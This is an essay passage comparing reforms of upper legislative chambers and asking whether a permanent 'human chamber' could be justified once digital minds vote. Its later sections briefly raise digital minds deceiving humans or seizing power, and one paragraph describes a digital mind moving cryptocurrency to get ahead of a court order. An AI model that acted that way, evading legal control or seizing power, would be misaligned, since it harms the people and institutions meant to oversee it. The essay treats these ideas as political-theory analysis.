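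The Bundesrat's power depends heavily on how many laws need its consent. German states carry out most federal laws, and a law that set the procedures they had to follow usually needed consent. The Constitutional Court ruled that a single such provision made the whole law subject to the Bundesrat's veto. By the 1994–98 parliament, 59.2% of new laws needed consent. Opposition parties that controlled enough state governments could then block or rewrite much of the federal government's program.

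In 2006 Germany's two largest parties, which were governing together, agreed on a reform. It let the federal parliament set most administrative procedures without the Bundesrat's consent, but allowed each state to replace them with its own. The states also gained exclusive control of subjects such as prisons and shop opening hours. *Föderalismus in Deutschland* (Leunig 2008) describes these powers as compensation for what the states lost in the Bundesrat. The reform passed both houses with the required two-thirds majority, so most state governments had accepted the exchange.

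| Parliament | Share of new laws needing the Bundesrat's consent |
|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 54.8% |
| 2002–05 | 50.6% |
| 2005–09 (reform in force from September 2006) | 41.8% |
| 2009–13 | 38.3% |
| 2013–17 | 35.8% |
| 2017–21 | 37.8% |
| 2021–25 | 34.7% |

In the present parliament, 48 of the 145 laws published by 3 July 2026 (33%) needed the Bundesrat's consent, according to the Bundestag's *Statistik der Gesetzgebung* (2026).

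The fall was smaller than expected. An earlier Bundestag study had calculated that only about a quarter of the laws passed between 1998 and 2005 would have needed consent under the new rules. The study assumed that the federal parliament would never forbid states to depart from its procedures, but parliament can still do so if the Bundesrat agrees. The percentages give a minor regulation the same weight as a major tax reform, and laws on taxes that the states share still need consent.

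Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that abolishes the principle that the states take part in federal lawmaking, but it sets no minimum level of participation. The share of federal laws that need the upper chamber's consent could therefore fall from 55% to 33% without breaking that rule.

### Six new states in nine months

A chamber's existing members can also lose influence when new members join. Between November 1889 and July 1890, the United States admitted North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, Washington, Idaho and Wyoming. The six states together had about 1.2 million people in the 1890 census, less than 2% of the country's population. They received twelve of the Senate's 88 seats, while New York, with about five times as many people, had two.

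Party advantage explains much of the timing. Democrats had resisted admitting Dakota, which was strongly Republican, and wanted to admit New Mexico, where they expected to win. When the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1888, the outgoing Democrats accepted a compromise that admitted four states and left New Mexico out. The new Republican majority then admitted Idaho and Wyoming but not New Mexico, which had more people than the two combined and did not become a state until 1912.

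All twelve of the first senators from the new states were Republicans. In the 1890 elections the party lost the House by a landslide but kept the Senate, which it could not have done without those states. Charles Stewart and Barry Weingast (1992) argue in *Stacking the Senate, Changing the Nation* that Republicans admitted states to protect their national policies from hostile majorities.

None of this affected the guarantee in Article V. Delaware still had the same vote as every other state, but the thirteen founding states' share of the Senate fell from 34% to 30% in less than a year. Congress can admit a state by an ordinary law, and an existing state can block the admission only if the new state would take some of its territory.

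### Abolition in New Zealand, hollowing out in Belgium

New Zealand's upper chamber, the Legislative Council, had no such protection. Governments appointed its members, for life until 1891 and for seven-year terms after that, and by the 1940s it seldom resisted them. Sidney Holland's National Party took office in 1949 promising to abolish the Council, and Holland appointed 25 members, known as the "suicide squad", to vote for abolition. The Council passed the bill in 1950 and ceased to exist on 1 January 1951. A parliamentary committee later proposed a new senate, but no government created one.

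Holland did what the British Liberals had only threatened to do. His opponents also had less to defend, because the Council's members represented no region or group that would object to losing them.

Belgium's Senate has lost its power much more slowly. *Toward a Unicameral Federalism in Belgium?* (El Berhoumi, 2025) describes a Senate that began in 1831 as a house for large landowners, with nearly the same powers as the Chamber of Representatives. In 1993, as Belgium became a federation, the Senate received 21 members from the parliaments of the country's language communities, but lost its part in many laws and its power to force a government to resign. A reform that took effect in 2014 gave regional and community parliaments 50 of the 60 seats and cut the Senate's powers further. The Senate now has so little work that the constitution calls it "a non-permanent body".

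The Belgian Senate became more representative of the country's constituent units as it lost the power to act for them. El Berhoumi blames party discipline, because senators repeated their parties' positions instead of defending their communities. Debates in the second house therefore seemed a waste of time, which made it easier to reduce the Senate's role again.

In June 2025 Belgium's federal government announced that it would seek to abolish the Senate from the next elections, due in 2029. A parliament can amend only the constitutional articles that the previous parliament listed before an election. The Brussels Times' *Belgium's Senate belongs to the past, says Bart De Wever* reports that the list omitted five crucial articles. The government therefore proposed to change Article 195, which sets the amendment procedure, before changing the rest.

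Abolishing Belgium's Senate takes eight votes, according to Belga's *Belgium takes first step towards abolition of Senate*. The first four, on Article 195, are complete. The Senate approved the change to that article in April 2026 by 36 votes to 8, with 14 abstentions, according to Belga's *Senate takes new step towards own abolition*. The Chamber approved it in early July by a two-thirds majority, as BRF reports in *Nächster Schritt zur Abschaffung des Senats*. After that vote, committees and full sittings of both houses still had to approve the abolition itself.

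If Belgium abolishes its Senate, German-speakers, who are less than 1% of the population, would lose their only guaranteed seat in the federal parliament. Dutch- and French-speakers have vetoes as language groups in the Chamber, so they do not need the Senate for protection. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has said he is confident of finding a solution for the German-speakers, but they cannot stop the abolition if he does not.

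### Three chambers that survived

Ireland's government tried to abolish its Senate in 2013. The Irish Senate can delay most bills for only 90 days, and ordinary voters elect none of its members. The prime minister nominates 11, six represent university graduates, and local councillors and members of parliament elect the other 43. The government promised fewer politicians and savings of €20 million a year. Early polls showed abolition well ahead, but 51.7% voted against it in the October referendum. Many opponents had argued for reforming the Senate, which was not an option on the ballot, and warned that abolition would give the government too much control over parliament.

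In December 2016, 59% of Italian voters rejected a plan to weaken the Senate, which has the same powers as the lower house, including the power to bring down a government. Prime Minister Matteo Renzi wanted to replace the 315 elected senators with 100 members, mostly regional councillors and mayors, who could not dismiss a government or vote on most laws. Both houses had approved the plan. Renzi had promised to resign if he lost, so the result partly reflects opinions of him. In 2020, about 70% of voters approved a cut to 200 elected senators, which left the Senate's powers unchanged.

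Canadian Prime Minister Stephen Harper wanted to limit senators' terms and hold elections whose winners he could recommend for appointment. He was willing to consider abolishing the Senate if reform proved impossible. His government asked the Supreme Court how much of this the federal parliament could do alone. Canada's constitution is unusual in protecting a chamber's seats, powers and method of selection separately. At least seven of the ten provinces, with at least half the population between them, must agree to any change in the Senate's powers, the way senators are selected or the number of seats a province has.

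Stephen Harper's government argued that Senate elections would not change how Canada's senators were selected, because the prime minister could ignore the results. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Reference re Senate Reform* in April 2014. It reasoned that elections would give senators a popular mandate and so change the Senate's role, even if the constitution's wording on appointments stayed the same. Elections and term limits therefore each needed the consent of at least seven provinces. Abolition needed the consent of all ten, because the Senate takes part in amending the constitution and removing it would change the amendment procedure. Harper dropped his plans for elections and term limits after the ruling.

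His successor, Justin Trudeau, informally changed how senators are chosen, which did not require any province's agreement. Since 2016 an independent board has suggested candidates, but prime ministers remain free to ignore its suggestions.

### Ways around Article V

Article V of the US Constitution says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. One idea for getting around this is to pass two amendments, the first deleting that guarantee and the second reallocating the seats. Article V does not expressly forbid deleting the guarantee, so three-quarters of the states could ratify both amendments without the consent of every state that would lose influence.

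The obvious objection is that a guarantee the other states could delete at any time would have been worthless. The delegates added it because small states feared being outvoted by the others. A court could treat the two amendments as a single act, as the Canadian Court did when it considered the effect of Harper's elections and not just their legal form.

Legal opinion in other countries is divided. Belgium had already used its two-step method in 2012. El Berhoumi reports that many legal scholars criticised it, but the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, did not consider it formally irregular. In 2005, Britain's highest court considered a similar method in a case about the ban on hunting with dogs. Several judges said that the Commons could not use the Parliament Acts to remove the Lords' veto over extending a parliament's term and then use them again to extend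 it. Lord Bingham thought it could. The British example is closer to Article V because both rules protect someone against the majority that would remove the protection, whereas Belgium's listing rule mainly gives voters an election before parliament changes the constitution.

Even if the two-step method is legal, it needs ratification by 38 of the 50 states. The thirteen least populous states, which together have 4.4% of the population, could block it.

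A second idea is to leave each state its two senators and move the Senate's powers elsewhere. An amendment could, for example, let the House override the Senate after a year, as the Commons can override the Lords. This fits the text better, since the states' votes would remain equal. Opponents can reply that the small states were promised more than an equal vote in a chamber with no power. That objection is persuasive if the Senate loses all its powers, but it doesn't clearly show which smaller changes would go too far. The amendment would still need ratification by 38 states.

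The US Senate has already lost some of its power without a constitutional amendment. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but presidents now often submit trade agreements to both houses as ordinary bills. The Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 by 61 to 38, which would not have been enough for a treaty. Submitting it as a bill gave the House a vote and meant that a minority of senators could not block it, although the Senate as a whole could still have rejected it.

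In 2019, the legal scholar Eric Orts argued in *The Atlantic* that Congress should take a more direct route and reallocate Senate seats by ordinary law. Each state would receive one senator for each hundredth of the national population, rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of one. California would have twelve senators, Texas nine and Vermont one, in a Senate of 110. Orts argued that Article V restricts only amendments, so it does not apply to a statute. He based Congress's authority to pass the law on the amendments that protect voting rights, such as the Fifteenth, which bars racial discrimination in voting and lets Congress enforce the ban. In his view, the states had consented to equal voting rights when they adopted those amendments.

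This argument has serious problems, first because the Constitution itself gives each state two senators and a statute cannot override it. The Seventeenth Amendment repeated the number in 1913, long after the Fifteenth. It would also be strange if a simple majority of Congress could do what three-quarters of the states cannot do by amendment. The voting-rights amendments forbid governments to deny the vote on grounds such as race and sex, and the Supreme Court has limited Congress to remedies proportionate to actual violations. Orts could answer that equal seats reduce the influence of racial minorities, but the Fifteenth Amendment does not mention how seats are distributed among states. His plan would also have to pass the present Senate, where 52 of the 100 members come from the 26 states that, on his figures, would lose a senator.

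*Pack the Union*, an unsigned 2020 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, proposed that Congress divide most of Washington, D.C., into 127 states, one for each neighbourhood. Together with six existing states, these could ratify an amendment moving the Senate's powers to a body that represents citizens equally. The plan is probably the strongest legally, because Congress has wide discretion over admissions. But a later Congress could respond by dividing states or territories friendly to it. Salisbury had suggested that the Conservatives respond in the same way with peers.

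### Who had to agree

In each case where a chamber kept its power, the government needed the agreement of people it could not appoint or replace. These chambers were not always popular or useful. The Irish Senate could do very little, and many Canadians regarded theirs as a home for retired politicians.

| Chamber | Proposed change | Whose agreement was necessary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 1911 | Delay instead of a veto | The Lords, whom new peers could outvote | Passed |
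| American Senate, 1913 | Direct election | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of state legislatures | Passed |
| New Zealand's Legislative Council, 1950 | Abolition | The Council, whom new members could outvote | Passed |
| Bundesrat, 2006 | Fewer laws needing consent | Two-thirds of both houses | Passed |
| Irish Senate, 2013 | Abolition | A majority of voters | Failed |
| Canadian Senate, 2014 | Elections and term limits, or abolition | Seven provinces, or all ten | Abandoned |
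| Italian Senate, 2016 | Fewer powers and indirect election | A majority of voters | Failed |
| Belgian Senate, 2026 | Abolition | Two-thirds of both houses | Undecided as of July 2026 |

A limit on the number of members protects an upper chamber as much as a demanding amendment rule does. Canada's constitution allows a government to add only four or eight senators to break a deadlock, and Brian Mulroney added the maximum of eight in 1990 to pass a sales tax. The US Constitution doesn't limit the number of new states that can be admitted, and each one adds two senators.

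These are only eight cases, and a shift of less than two percentage points would have changed the Irish result. In three of them, people outside the government had a real veto and chose not to use it. German state governments accepted other powers in exchange, and most Belgian parties no longer see any use for their Senate. In 1913 any thirteen American state legislatures could have kept the right to choose senators by refusing to ratify the Seventeenth Amendment, but most legislatures no longer wanted that right.

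## Territories people can move between and groups they cannot join

A Californian who moves to Wyoming gains all the extra weight that Wyoming's residents have in the Senate. A digital mind could not gain a vote in a human chamber by moving anywhere. If this difference matters, equal seats for small states are a poor precedent for a permanent human share. The argument has six steps:

1. A small state's extra weight belongs to whoever lives there, not to particular people and their descendants.
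2. People can move into the state or out of it.
3. So the rule does not permanently assign anyone a lesser vote.
4. Unequal votes are easier to justify if nobody has a lesser vote permanently.
5. A human chamber would give weight to one kind of being, which other kinds could not join.
6. So this justification for equal state seats does not extend to a human chamber.

### Who can move, and who does

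American law now largely supports the first two premises. The Fourteenth Amendment makes every US citizen a citizen of the state where they live, and in 1972 the Supreme Court struck down a Tennessee rule that made newcomers wait a year before voting. But both premises were once false for many people. In 1900 Black people were a majority in Mississippi and South Carolina, but those states kept nearly all of them from voting, so the extra weight belonged to white residents. Enslaved people could not leave a state, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 barred Black people from settling there. The Swiss constitution of 1848 guaranteed the right to settle in any canton only to Christians, until voters and cantons extended it to Jews in 1866.

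Only about 8 million Americans, or one in forty, use the right to move to another state in a typical year, and hardly anyone does so to gain a more powerful vote. Moving costs money and often means leaving a job or relatives, and many Californians therefore keep their weaker Senate vote for life.

Any Californian could gain more weight in the Senate by moving to Wyoming, but they could not all do so at once, because the advantage shrinks as Wyoming's population grows. If 1% of Californians moved there, its population would grow by about two-thirds, and the ratio between the two states' populations would fall from 68.5 to about 40. The newcomers would have more weight than before, but less than Wyoming's residents have now.

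Being able to escape a disadvantage does not make it fair. If homeowners had two votes and tenants had one, tenants could reasonably complain even though the law let them buy houses. Alabamians could move from a city to a rural county, but in *Reynolds v. Sims* the Supreme Court held that the weight of a citizen's vote cannot depend on where they live. So free movement may answer one objection to equal state seats, but it cannot justify them on its own.

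Representation by territory also favors some groups over others. Equal Senate seats reduce the representation of Latinos, for example, although the rule does not mention race. Richer people can also move more easily. The small Swiss canton of Zug attracts them with low taxes, and its housing is among the most expensive in the country.

These effects can change while the rule stays the same. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970, many of them for large northern states. Those states had fewer senators per resident, but the migrants could vote there.

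### Why open membership still matters

Even if few people use it, the right to move between states affects how a government can justify unequal representation to the people it disadvantages. It can tell a Californian that anyone living in California would have the same vote, and that the Californian would have a Wyoming vote after moving to Wyoming. That justification depends on where people live, whereas a government that favours a closed group has to justify its rule by what people are, and the rule applies to them for life.

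Movement between states also gives people some stake in how equal representation treats both large and small states. More than a quarter of US residents were born in a different state from the one they live in, so many people in large states have lived in small ones or have relatives there. A digital mind could not expect to become a human voter, so it would not gain a stake in the human side of the rule this way.

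A defender of the human chamber could point out that citizenship is also a closed group for most people, who acquire it at birth, and that democracies deny foreigners a vote in national elections. But most democracies let long-term residents become citizens. Where they make this very difficult, critics object that people live permanently under laws they have no part in making. Critics might object to a human chamber for the same reason, although digital minds would at least have votes in the other house.

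Open membership protects places rather than the people who now live in them. Wyoming's residents cannot stop newcomers from outvoting them. If digital minds could vote wherever their hardware was, a data centre in Wyoming running 600,000 of them would outnumber the state's human population and could choose its senators. A human chamber would have to be closed to protect humans, even though its closed membership is what makes it hard to justify.

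### Voting by order in France

European monarchies once had assemblies that gave equal weight to different groups of people. In the French Estates-General, the clergy were the First Estate, the nobility the Second, and everyone else the Third. Peasants alone made up about 80% of the population, according to Columbia College's *The French Revolution*. Under the traditional procedure, called voting by order, each estate met separately and cast one vote. The clergy and nobility, who were exempt from many taxes, could therefore outvote the rest of France two to one.

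King Louis XVI, who was nearly bankrupt, summoned the Estates-General for 1789, its first meeting since 1614. That January the priest Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès published a pamphlet against voting by order, *What Is the Third Estate?* A translation accompanies Lembcke and Weber's *Introduction to Sieyès's Political Theory* (2014). Sieyès estimated that there were 81,400 clergy by adding up parish priests, canons, monks, nuns and others. He estimated that there were 110,000 nobles by taking a generous figure of 2,000 noble families in Brittany, assuming five people in each, and multiplying by eleven because Brittany had an eleventh of the French population. Modern estimates are mostly higher, but still only 1 or 2% of the population.

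By his figures, fewer than 200,000 people had two-thirds of the votes in a country of 25 or 26 million. The malapportionment index would be about 0.66, compared with 0.36 for the American Senate.

Sieyès defined a nation as a body of people who live under common laws and share a legislature. He argued that the Third Estate was a complete nation by itself because it did all the private work that kept society going and nineteen-twentieths of the public work. In his view, nobles had placed themselves outside the nation by having their own laws and representatives. He also argued that a nation's common will can only be the will of the majority of its members, and that no constitution can turn a minority into a majority. Counting 200,000 people as two-thirds of the common will therefore amounted to claiming that "two and two make five".

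This last argument also applies to territories. Sieyès noted that everyone thought it fair for the large district of Poitou to send more deputies than the small district of Gex. A compact theorist would answer that Delaware had been a separate state and Gex had not, but Sieyès's arithmetic excludes that distinction.

His comparison of the two privileged estates bears more directly on closed groups. He objected less to the clergy than to the nobility, which he called a caste, because the clergy was a profession that any citizen could enter and it performed a public service. A bishop could refuse to ordain a dishonest man, he wrote, but "how can one prevent him from being born?"

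The nobility was not completely closed, since rich commoners could buy offices that made them nobles. Older families looked down on the newcomers, and in some assemblies would not sit with anyone who could not prove four generations of nobility. Sieyès thought that letting more people in would not help, because anyone who gained a privilege also gained an interest in keeping it. In the same way, a Californian who moves to Wyoming gains a reason to defend a system that gives Wyoming as many senators as California.

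### May and June 1789

The towns had asked for three changes: that only commoners represent the Third Estate, that it have as many deputies as the other two estates combined, and that deputies vote as individuals. In December 1788 the king's council granted the second request but did not settle the third. The extra deputies would make little difference if each estate had one vote, but if deputies voted as individuals, the Third Estate would need only a few allies among the parish priests and reforming nobles to win.

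The Estates-General opened at Versailles on 5 May with about 600 deputies from the Third Estate and 300 from each of the others. The dispute began over who should check the deputies' credentials. The Third Estate refused to check its own separately, because that would have meant accepting that it was a separate order. On 10 June, after five weeks of deadlock, Sieyès persuaded it to invite the others one last time and then proceed without them. A few parish priests came. On 17 June the deputies voted 490 to 90 to call themselves the National Assembly.

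Three days later they found their hall locked, moved to an indoor tennis court, and swore not to separate until France had a constitution. On 23 June the king ordered the estates to meet separately, and the Assembly refused. By then most of the clergy's deputies and some nobles were ready to join it, and on 27 June the king told the rest to join.

No existing procedure allowed the Third Estate to do this. Sieyès had argued that none was necessary, because a nation can change its constitution however it chooses. The privileged orders had relied on a veto, but it failed once the majority's representatives stopped recognising it and the king did not use force to uphold it.

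### Sweden's estates vote to end themselves

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, had four estates: nobles, clergy, burghers (licensed townsmen) and landowning peasants. Changing the constitution required the consent of all four, so the nobles, who were less than 1% of the population, could have blocked reform. The chief minister, Louis De Geer, a nobleman, drew up a plan to replace the estates with two elected chambers, and the estates had to decide on it in 1865.

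The peasants approved the plan unanimously and the burghers almost unanimously, while the clergy waited for the nobles to decide, according to Grimberg (1935) in *A History of Sweden*. The nobles debated for four days in December while crowds gathered outside, then approved the plan by 361 votes to 294, according to *The Swedish House of Nobility as a Legal History Arena*. It would have failed if 34 of its supporters had voted against it. The clergy accepted it the next day without a formal vote, and the new constitution took effect in 1866.

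The nobles were acting only partly out of principle. *A History of Sweden* relates that King Charles XV had opposed the reform until De Geer's ministers threatened to resign. By December, public opinion was strongly in favour. The nobles also expected to keep much of their influence, because local councils would elect the new First Chamber and only wealthy men could sit in it. Many nobles did sit in it, including its first speaker, who had presided over the last House of Nobility.

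Voting now depended on property and income instead of estate. A poor man could in theory become rich enough to vote, but the Riksdag's *The development of democracy in Sweden* says that only 6% of the population had the vote, or just over a fifth of men. Open membership is therefore not enough to rely on, since a group that anyone may join can still exclude nearly everyone. Women could not qualify. In 1912 the Second Chamber voted by 140 to 66 to let them vote for the Riksdag, but the First Chamber rejected the bill by 86 to 58. Women first voted in a Riksdag election in 1921.

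### Privilege and protection

The French nobility used its separate vote to defend tax exemptions and a near-monopoly of high office. Humans might need a chamber for a better reason, to avoid losing their homes and incomes to a much larger population. The example of the estates therefore counts more against giving a veto to closed groups that use it to keep power over others than against giving one to closed groups that need protection. But a human chamber might both protect humans and preserve their power over digital minds, because when those minds first gained the vote, humans would probably still own nearly everything, including the hardware the minds ran on.

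Reserving seats for closed groups can also exclude people, even when the fear that led to the arrangement is real. The peace agreement that ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1995 gave Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs five seats each in the upper chamber. Citizens who belong to none of the three groups, such as Jews and Roma, cannot sit there. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this exclusion was discrimination, although it accepted that the arrangement had helped to end the war.

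### Who would count as human

Bosnia relies on people to declare which group they belong to. A human chamber could not do that, since any digital mind that wanted a vote could declare itself human. The chamber would need a legal definition of "human", and some future persons would be hard to classify.

Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles that bear on the choice. Both concern moral status, meaning how much a being's interests matter for its own sake. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence.

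Bostrom and Shulman later describe two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, so babies and pets matter more than their own abilities would suggest. Shelly Kagan gives severely cognitively disabled humans a higher status than animals with similar abilities, because the process that created those humans could easily have produced someone with typical abilities.

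Equal status also does not always require equal treatment. People may favour their families, keep promises, or respond to different needs. Bostrom and Shulman give the political example of a law meant to discourage illegal mass replication of minds by giving the copies less power than similar minds with a different origin.

The table applies three possible definitions of a human voter to four cases.

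| Case | Has a living human brain | Is the same person as someone born human | Has a human psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uploaded person | No | Yes, if uploading is survival | Yes |
| A copy of that person | No | Disputed | Yes |
| A human with extensive digital parts | Depends on how much is digital | Yes | Yes |
| A digital mind psychologically like a human | No | No | Yes |

Suppose Ana's doctors scan her dying brain and run an exact emulation of it on a computer. Bostrom and Shulman think this could count as survival, much like waking from a coma. If the law required a living brain, Ana would lose her vote in the human chamber that day, although she had the same memories and family. If her experience is also the same, this is discrimination by substrate. Someone who thinks only living brains can be conscious would say Ana has died, and there may be no test to settle the matter.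 But the danger of mass copying doesn't justify excluding her while only one emulation of her exists.

**A human with extensive digital parts.** Ana's brother Luis has a disease that slowly destroys brain tissue, and over thirty years surgeons replace his brain piece by piece with electronics. Any percentage of replacement at which the law declared him no longer human would be arbitrary. If he keeps his vote throughout, he ends up in the same position as Ana, with a fully digital brain that works as the original did. Nothing in the principles justifies treating them differently just because his change was gradual and hers was sudden.

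If Ana, an uploaded person, copies herself, the copy differs from her only in origin, so it has the same moral status. But if every copy had a full vote, Ana could multiply her votes without limit. Shulman and Bostrom's idea of sharing one vote among Ana and her copies would prevent this. If she made nine copies, she and each copy would have a tenth of a vote.

Whether that is fair depends partly on whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the same one, which Shulman and Bostrom leave open. Sharing seems reasonable on the day of copying, when all ten think alike, but much less so after twenty years, when each has her own work, friends and opinions. Children do not get a fraction of their parents' votes, and a copy, like a child, did not choose how she came to exist.

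**A digital mind psychologically like a human.** Engineers build Theo from scratch, with thoughts and feelings much like a human's. If Theo has the same functionality and experience as an uploaded person like Ana, the ontogeny principle gives them equal status, so a chamber that admits Ana and excludes Theo needs another reason. Relationships are a doubtful reason, because Theo may have human friends and colleagues. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people might have closer ties to AI systems they work with than to human strangers on the other side of the world. A promise is a better reason, because Ana could say that the state guaranteed her a share of power before she uploaded, and Theo could not.

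Defining voters by their psychology would admit Theo and any number of similar minds, so the chamber would no longer protect humans from being outnumbered. It might also exclude some humans with severe cognitive disabilities, unless the law made an exception of the kind Warren or Kagan would support. Defining voters by personal continuity avoids both problems, but it would allow movement in only one direction, since humans could become digital and keep their votes while digital minds could never become human voters.

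The danger of mass copying might justify excluding minds like Theo as a group. Such an exclusion goes further than Bostrom and Shulman's example, because Theo's creation was legal and Theo may never make a copy. They do allow that the principles may need limits for society to agree on a workable arrangement. But without a further test, that allowance could excuse almost any inequality that a powerful group insisted on, including voting by order.

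## Could humans and digital minds make such a compact?

Even if the law settled who counts as human, humans would still have to explain why digital minds should accept a chamber they could never join. Small American states could answer a similar question by pointing out that the other states had agreed to equal Senate votes to bring them into the union.

Nobody seems to have published a developed proposal for a human chamber, but compact theory suggests how a supporter might argue for one:

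1. Humans and digital minds exist as separate parties before they form a political union.
2. Each party could refuse to join.
3. Humans make equal weight the price of joining, and digital minds accept.
4. The agreement binds humans and digital minds who come into existence later.
5. It stays binding however many digital minds there are.
6. Someone can enforce it after digital minds have stopped needing humans.

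If all six premises hold, humans have a right to half of the legislature's power and a way to keep it.

### Creating the other party

Delaware had its own laws and legislature before it joined the union. Digital minds would begin inside human societies, on hardware that somebody already owned, so they would be more like Oklahoma, a state that the union created. That comparison doesn't help the human side, because Oklahoma joined with the same political standing as older states.

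In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that people who make a humanlike AI owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents do, because they are responsible for its existence and largely for its happiness or misery. A defender might say that humans may set the terms because digital minds owe them their existence, but Schwitzgebel thinks this gets the relationship backwards. Bradley and Saad make a related point in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* about Emma, an imaginary AI system. The company that created her can hardly plead self-defence for destroying her, because it knew the danger when it made her.

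By the same reasoning, humans who choose to create an enormous electorate have little right to complain when it outvotes them. But a few companies and governments would probably make that choice. Most of the people who might lose their pensions or homes would have had no part in it, so their complaint is about as good as Delaware's.

The two groups could also become separate parties later. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and digital minds might need separate principles of justice, with mutual recognition and some constitutional links. If digital minds governed themselves for a time before anyone proposed a joint legislature, they would be a party to the compact much as Delaware was. Humans would first have to let them own hardware, buy energy and make laws, and might then have little left to bargain with.

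Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether a human could opt in to the constitution governing artificial persons, and whether an artificial person could opt in to the human one. Free movement in both directions would answer the objection that a human chamber is closed, but digital minds could then join it and outvote its human members.

### Consent by design

New Jersey could have stayed out of the union, though it would have lost something by doing so. A digital mind whose owner can switch it off has no comparable choice, and under the laws that Idaho and three other US states have passed, it would have no legal standing to bargain either. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would bar AI from legal personhood, declare that it is not conscious, or make related rules. Many of the bills share nearly identical text, and they have met almost no organised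 opposition. Their supporters' motives include religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for harm. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator is introducing a similar bill.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by a wide range of political and civil organisations, goes further. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote its demands that nobody grant AI systems legal personhood or design systems that would deserve it. If every developer obeyed the design ban, humans would not need a chamber. A ban on personhood alone would only postpone the question. If legislatures later lifted it, digital minds would receive political rights as a concession from humans rather than as their half of a bargain.

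Digital minds might still have some practical power without legal standing. *Ohio House Bill 469* criticises a bill that would stop the state's courts from recognising AI as able to own or control property. It points out that whoever holds the private keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the coins. If a court ordered a developer to sell them, a digital mind with the keys could move the coins first.

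A harder problem is that humans might decide what digital minds want. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is permissible to design new minds to reliably support human rights and privileges. Few people object when parents pass on values through education and example, but many more would object if parents genetically engineered a child to hold particular attitudes, because this bypasses the child's own mind and will.

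Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies. First, parents can leave human reproduction to its default course, but a programmer has to choose some training objective and some preferences, and might reasonably choose those with better consequences. Second, an engineered human might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the implanted ones, and suffer guilt or frustration. Designers might avoid this in digital minds by making them more unified, or by adding respect for human interests with a "light touch" that leaves them free to pursue everything else.

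These are reasonable answers to the charge that designing preferences is always wrong, but they do not make the result an agreement. If Virginia had been able to choose the opinions of Delaware's delegates, nobody would treat their votes as evidence that Delaware had accepted the terms. Bostrom and Shulman themselves later wrote that informed consent does not reliably protect even AIs as capable as human adults, particularly when someone has engineered the consent. They also describe an unusually compliant individual that copies itself to meet demand for compliant workers, until the copies form an enormous exploited underclass. If each copy could vote in a referendum, a trillion copies of one agreeable mind could ratify a constitution.

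Bradley and Saad add that a developer cannot get Emma's consent before the process that produces it. Her consent is also not informed, because her training involves deceiving her, and the training changes her so much that her agreement at one stage is weak evidence that she would agree at the next. Developers may also have commercial reasons to shape consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that companies might train AI systems to prefer servitude, or to deny being sentient whether or not they are.

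Digital minds' agreement therefore cannot by itself justify a fixed human share of power if they were designed to agree. The terms would have to be ones that a mind free to form its own views could reasonably accept.

### What each side could offer

At the Philadelphia convention, the weaker side demanded equal representation. Humans would be the stronger side at first, with all the votes and most of the hardware, and would need protection only later. Elbridge Gerry was in a similar position when he proposed capping the western states' seats, and the convention rejected his proposal.

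Early strength is also a poor basis for a permanent right. Shulman and Bostrom note that some contractarian theories, which base justice on what parties would agree to, might entitle humans to a large share of resources while humans were much more powerful than digital minds. They also warn that weighting claims by bargaining power comes very close to "might makes right". Such a theory gives humans no lasting claim, because their fair share would shrink as digital minds grew stronger.

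Humans could offer digital minds legal protection, property and votes sooner than they would otherwise get them. Seats in a legislature would be worth much more to them than representation a company could provide. Bradley and Saad think a welfare officer at the company that made Emma may be necessary but would be far from sufficient, because she also lives under laws and political systems that the company does not control.

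The same concessions might make humans safer or less safe. They could make a takeover easier, and humans might lose influence gradually even without one. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out, digital people who could pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive humans or seize power. A human chamber might limit the danger and keep much of the benefit, so both sides could have a reason to accept one. This exchange would not fix the human share at half of all power, because humans might settle for less, or digital minds might have no practical choice but to let them have more.

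### Terms for minds that do not exist yet

Minds that ran a thousand times faster than humans would experience nineteen years, the lifespan Jefferson would have allowed a constitution, in about a week. Digital populations might also turn over quickly. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to frequent deletion of older minds and their replacement by newer ones on the same hardware, so most digital citizens might have been created since the last election.

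Copies are a partial exception, because a copy made the day after ratification would remember agreeing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI may share rights and responsibilities, just as a person is responsible for what they did years earlier. On that view, the agreement would bind a signer's copies more firmly than it would bind a human signer's grandchildren. But the reasoning weakens as the copies become less alike, and it does not apply to a newly designed mind.

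For everyone else, the agreement would have to be justified by what later members gained from it. A digital mind created under its terms would have legal protection and a vote in the larger house. It could still reasonably object if a better arrangement became available and the permanent terms blocked it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. A chamber that both sides could agree to change would fit that advice better than a permanent one.

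### A thousand digital minds for every human

Suppose eight billion humans share a government with eight trillion digital minds, a thousand for each human. If there were a million digital minds and their number doubled every year, there would be eight trillion in about 23 years. The table gives the human share of votes under three rules, both for this case and for a million digital minds per human.

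| Rule | Human share at 1,000 per human | Human share at 1 million per human |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal units | 50% | 50% |
| Square root of population | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Proportional to population | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

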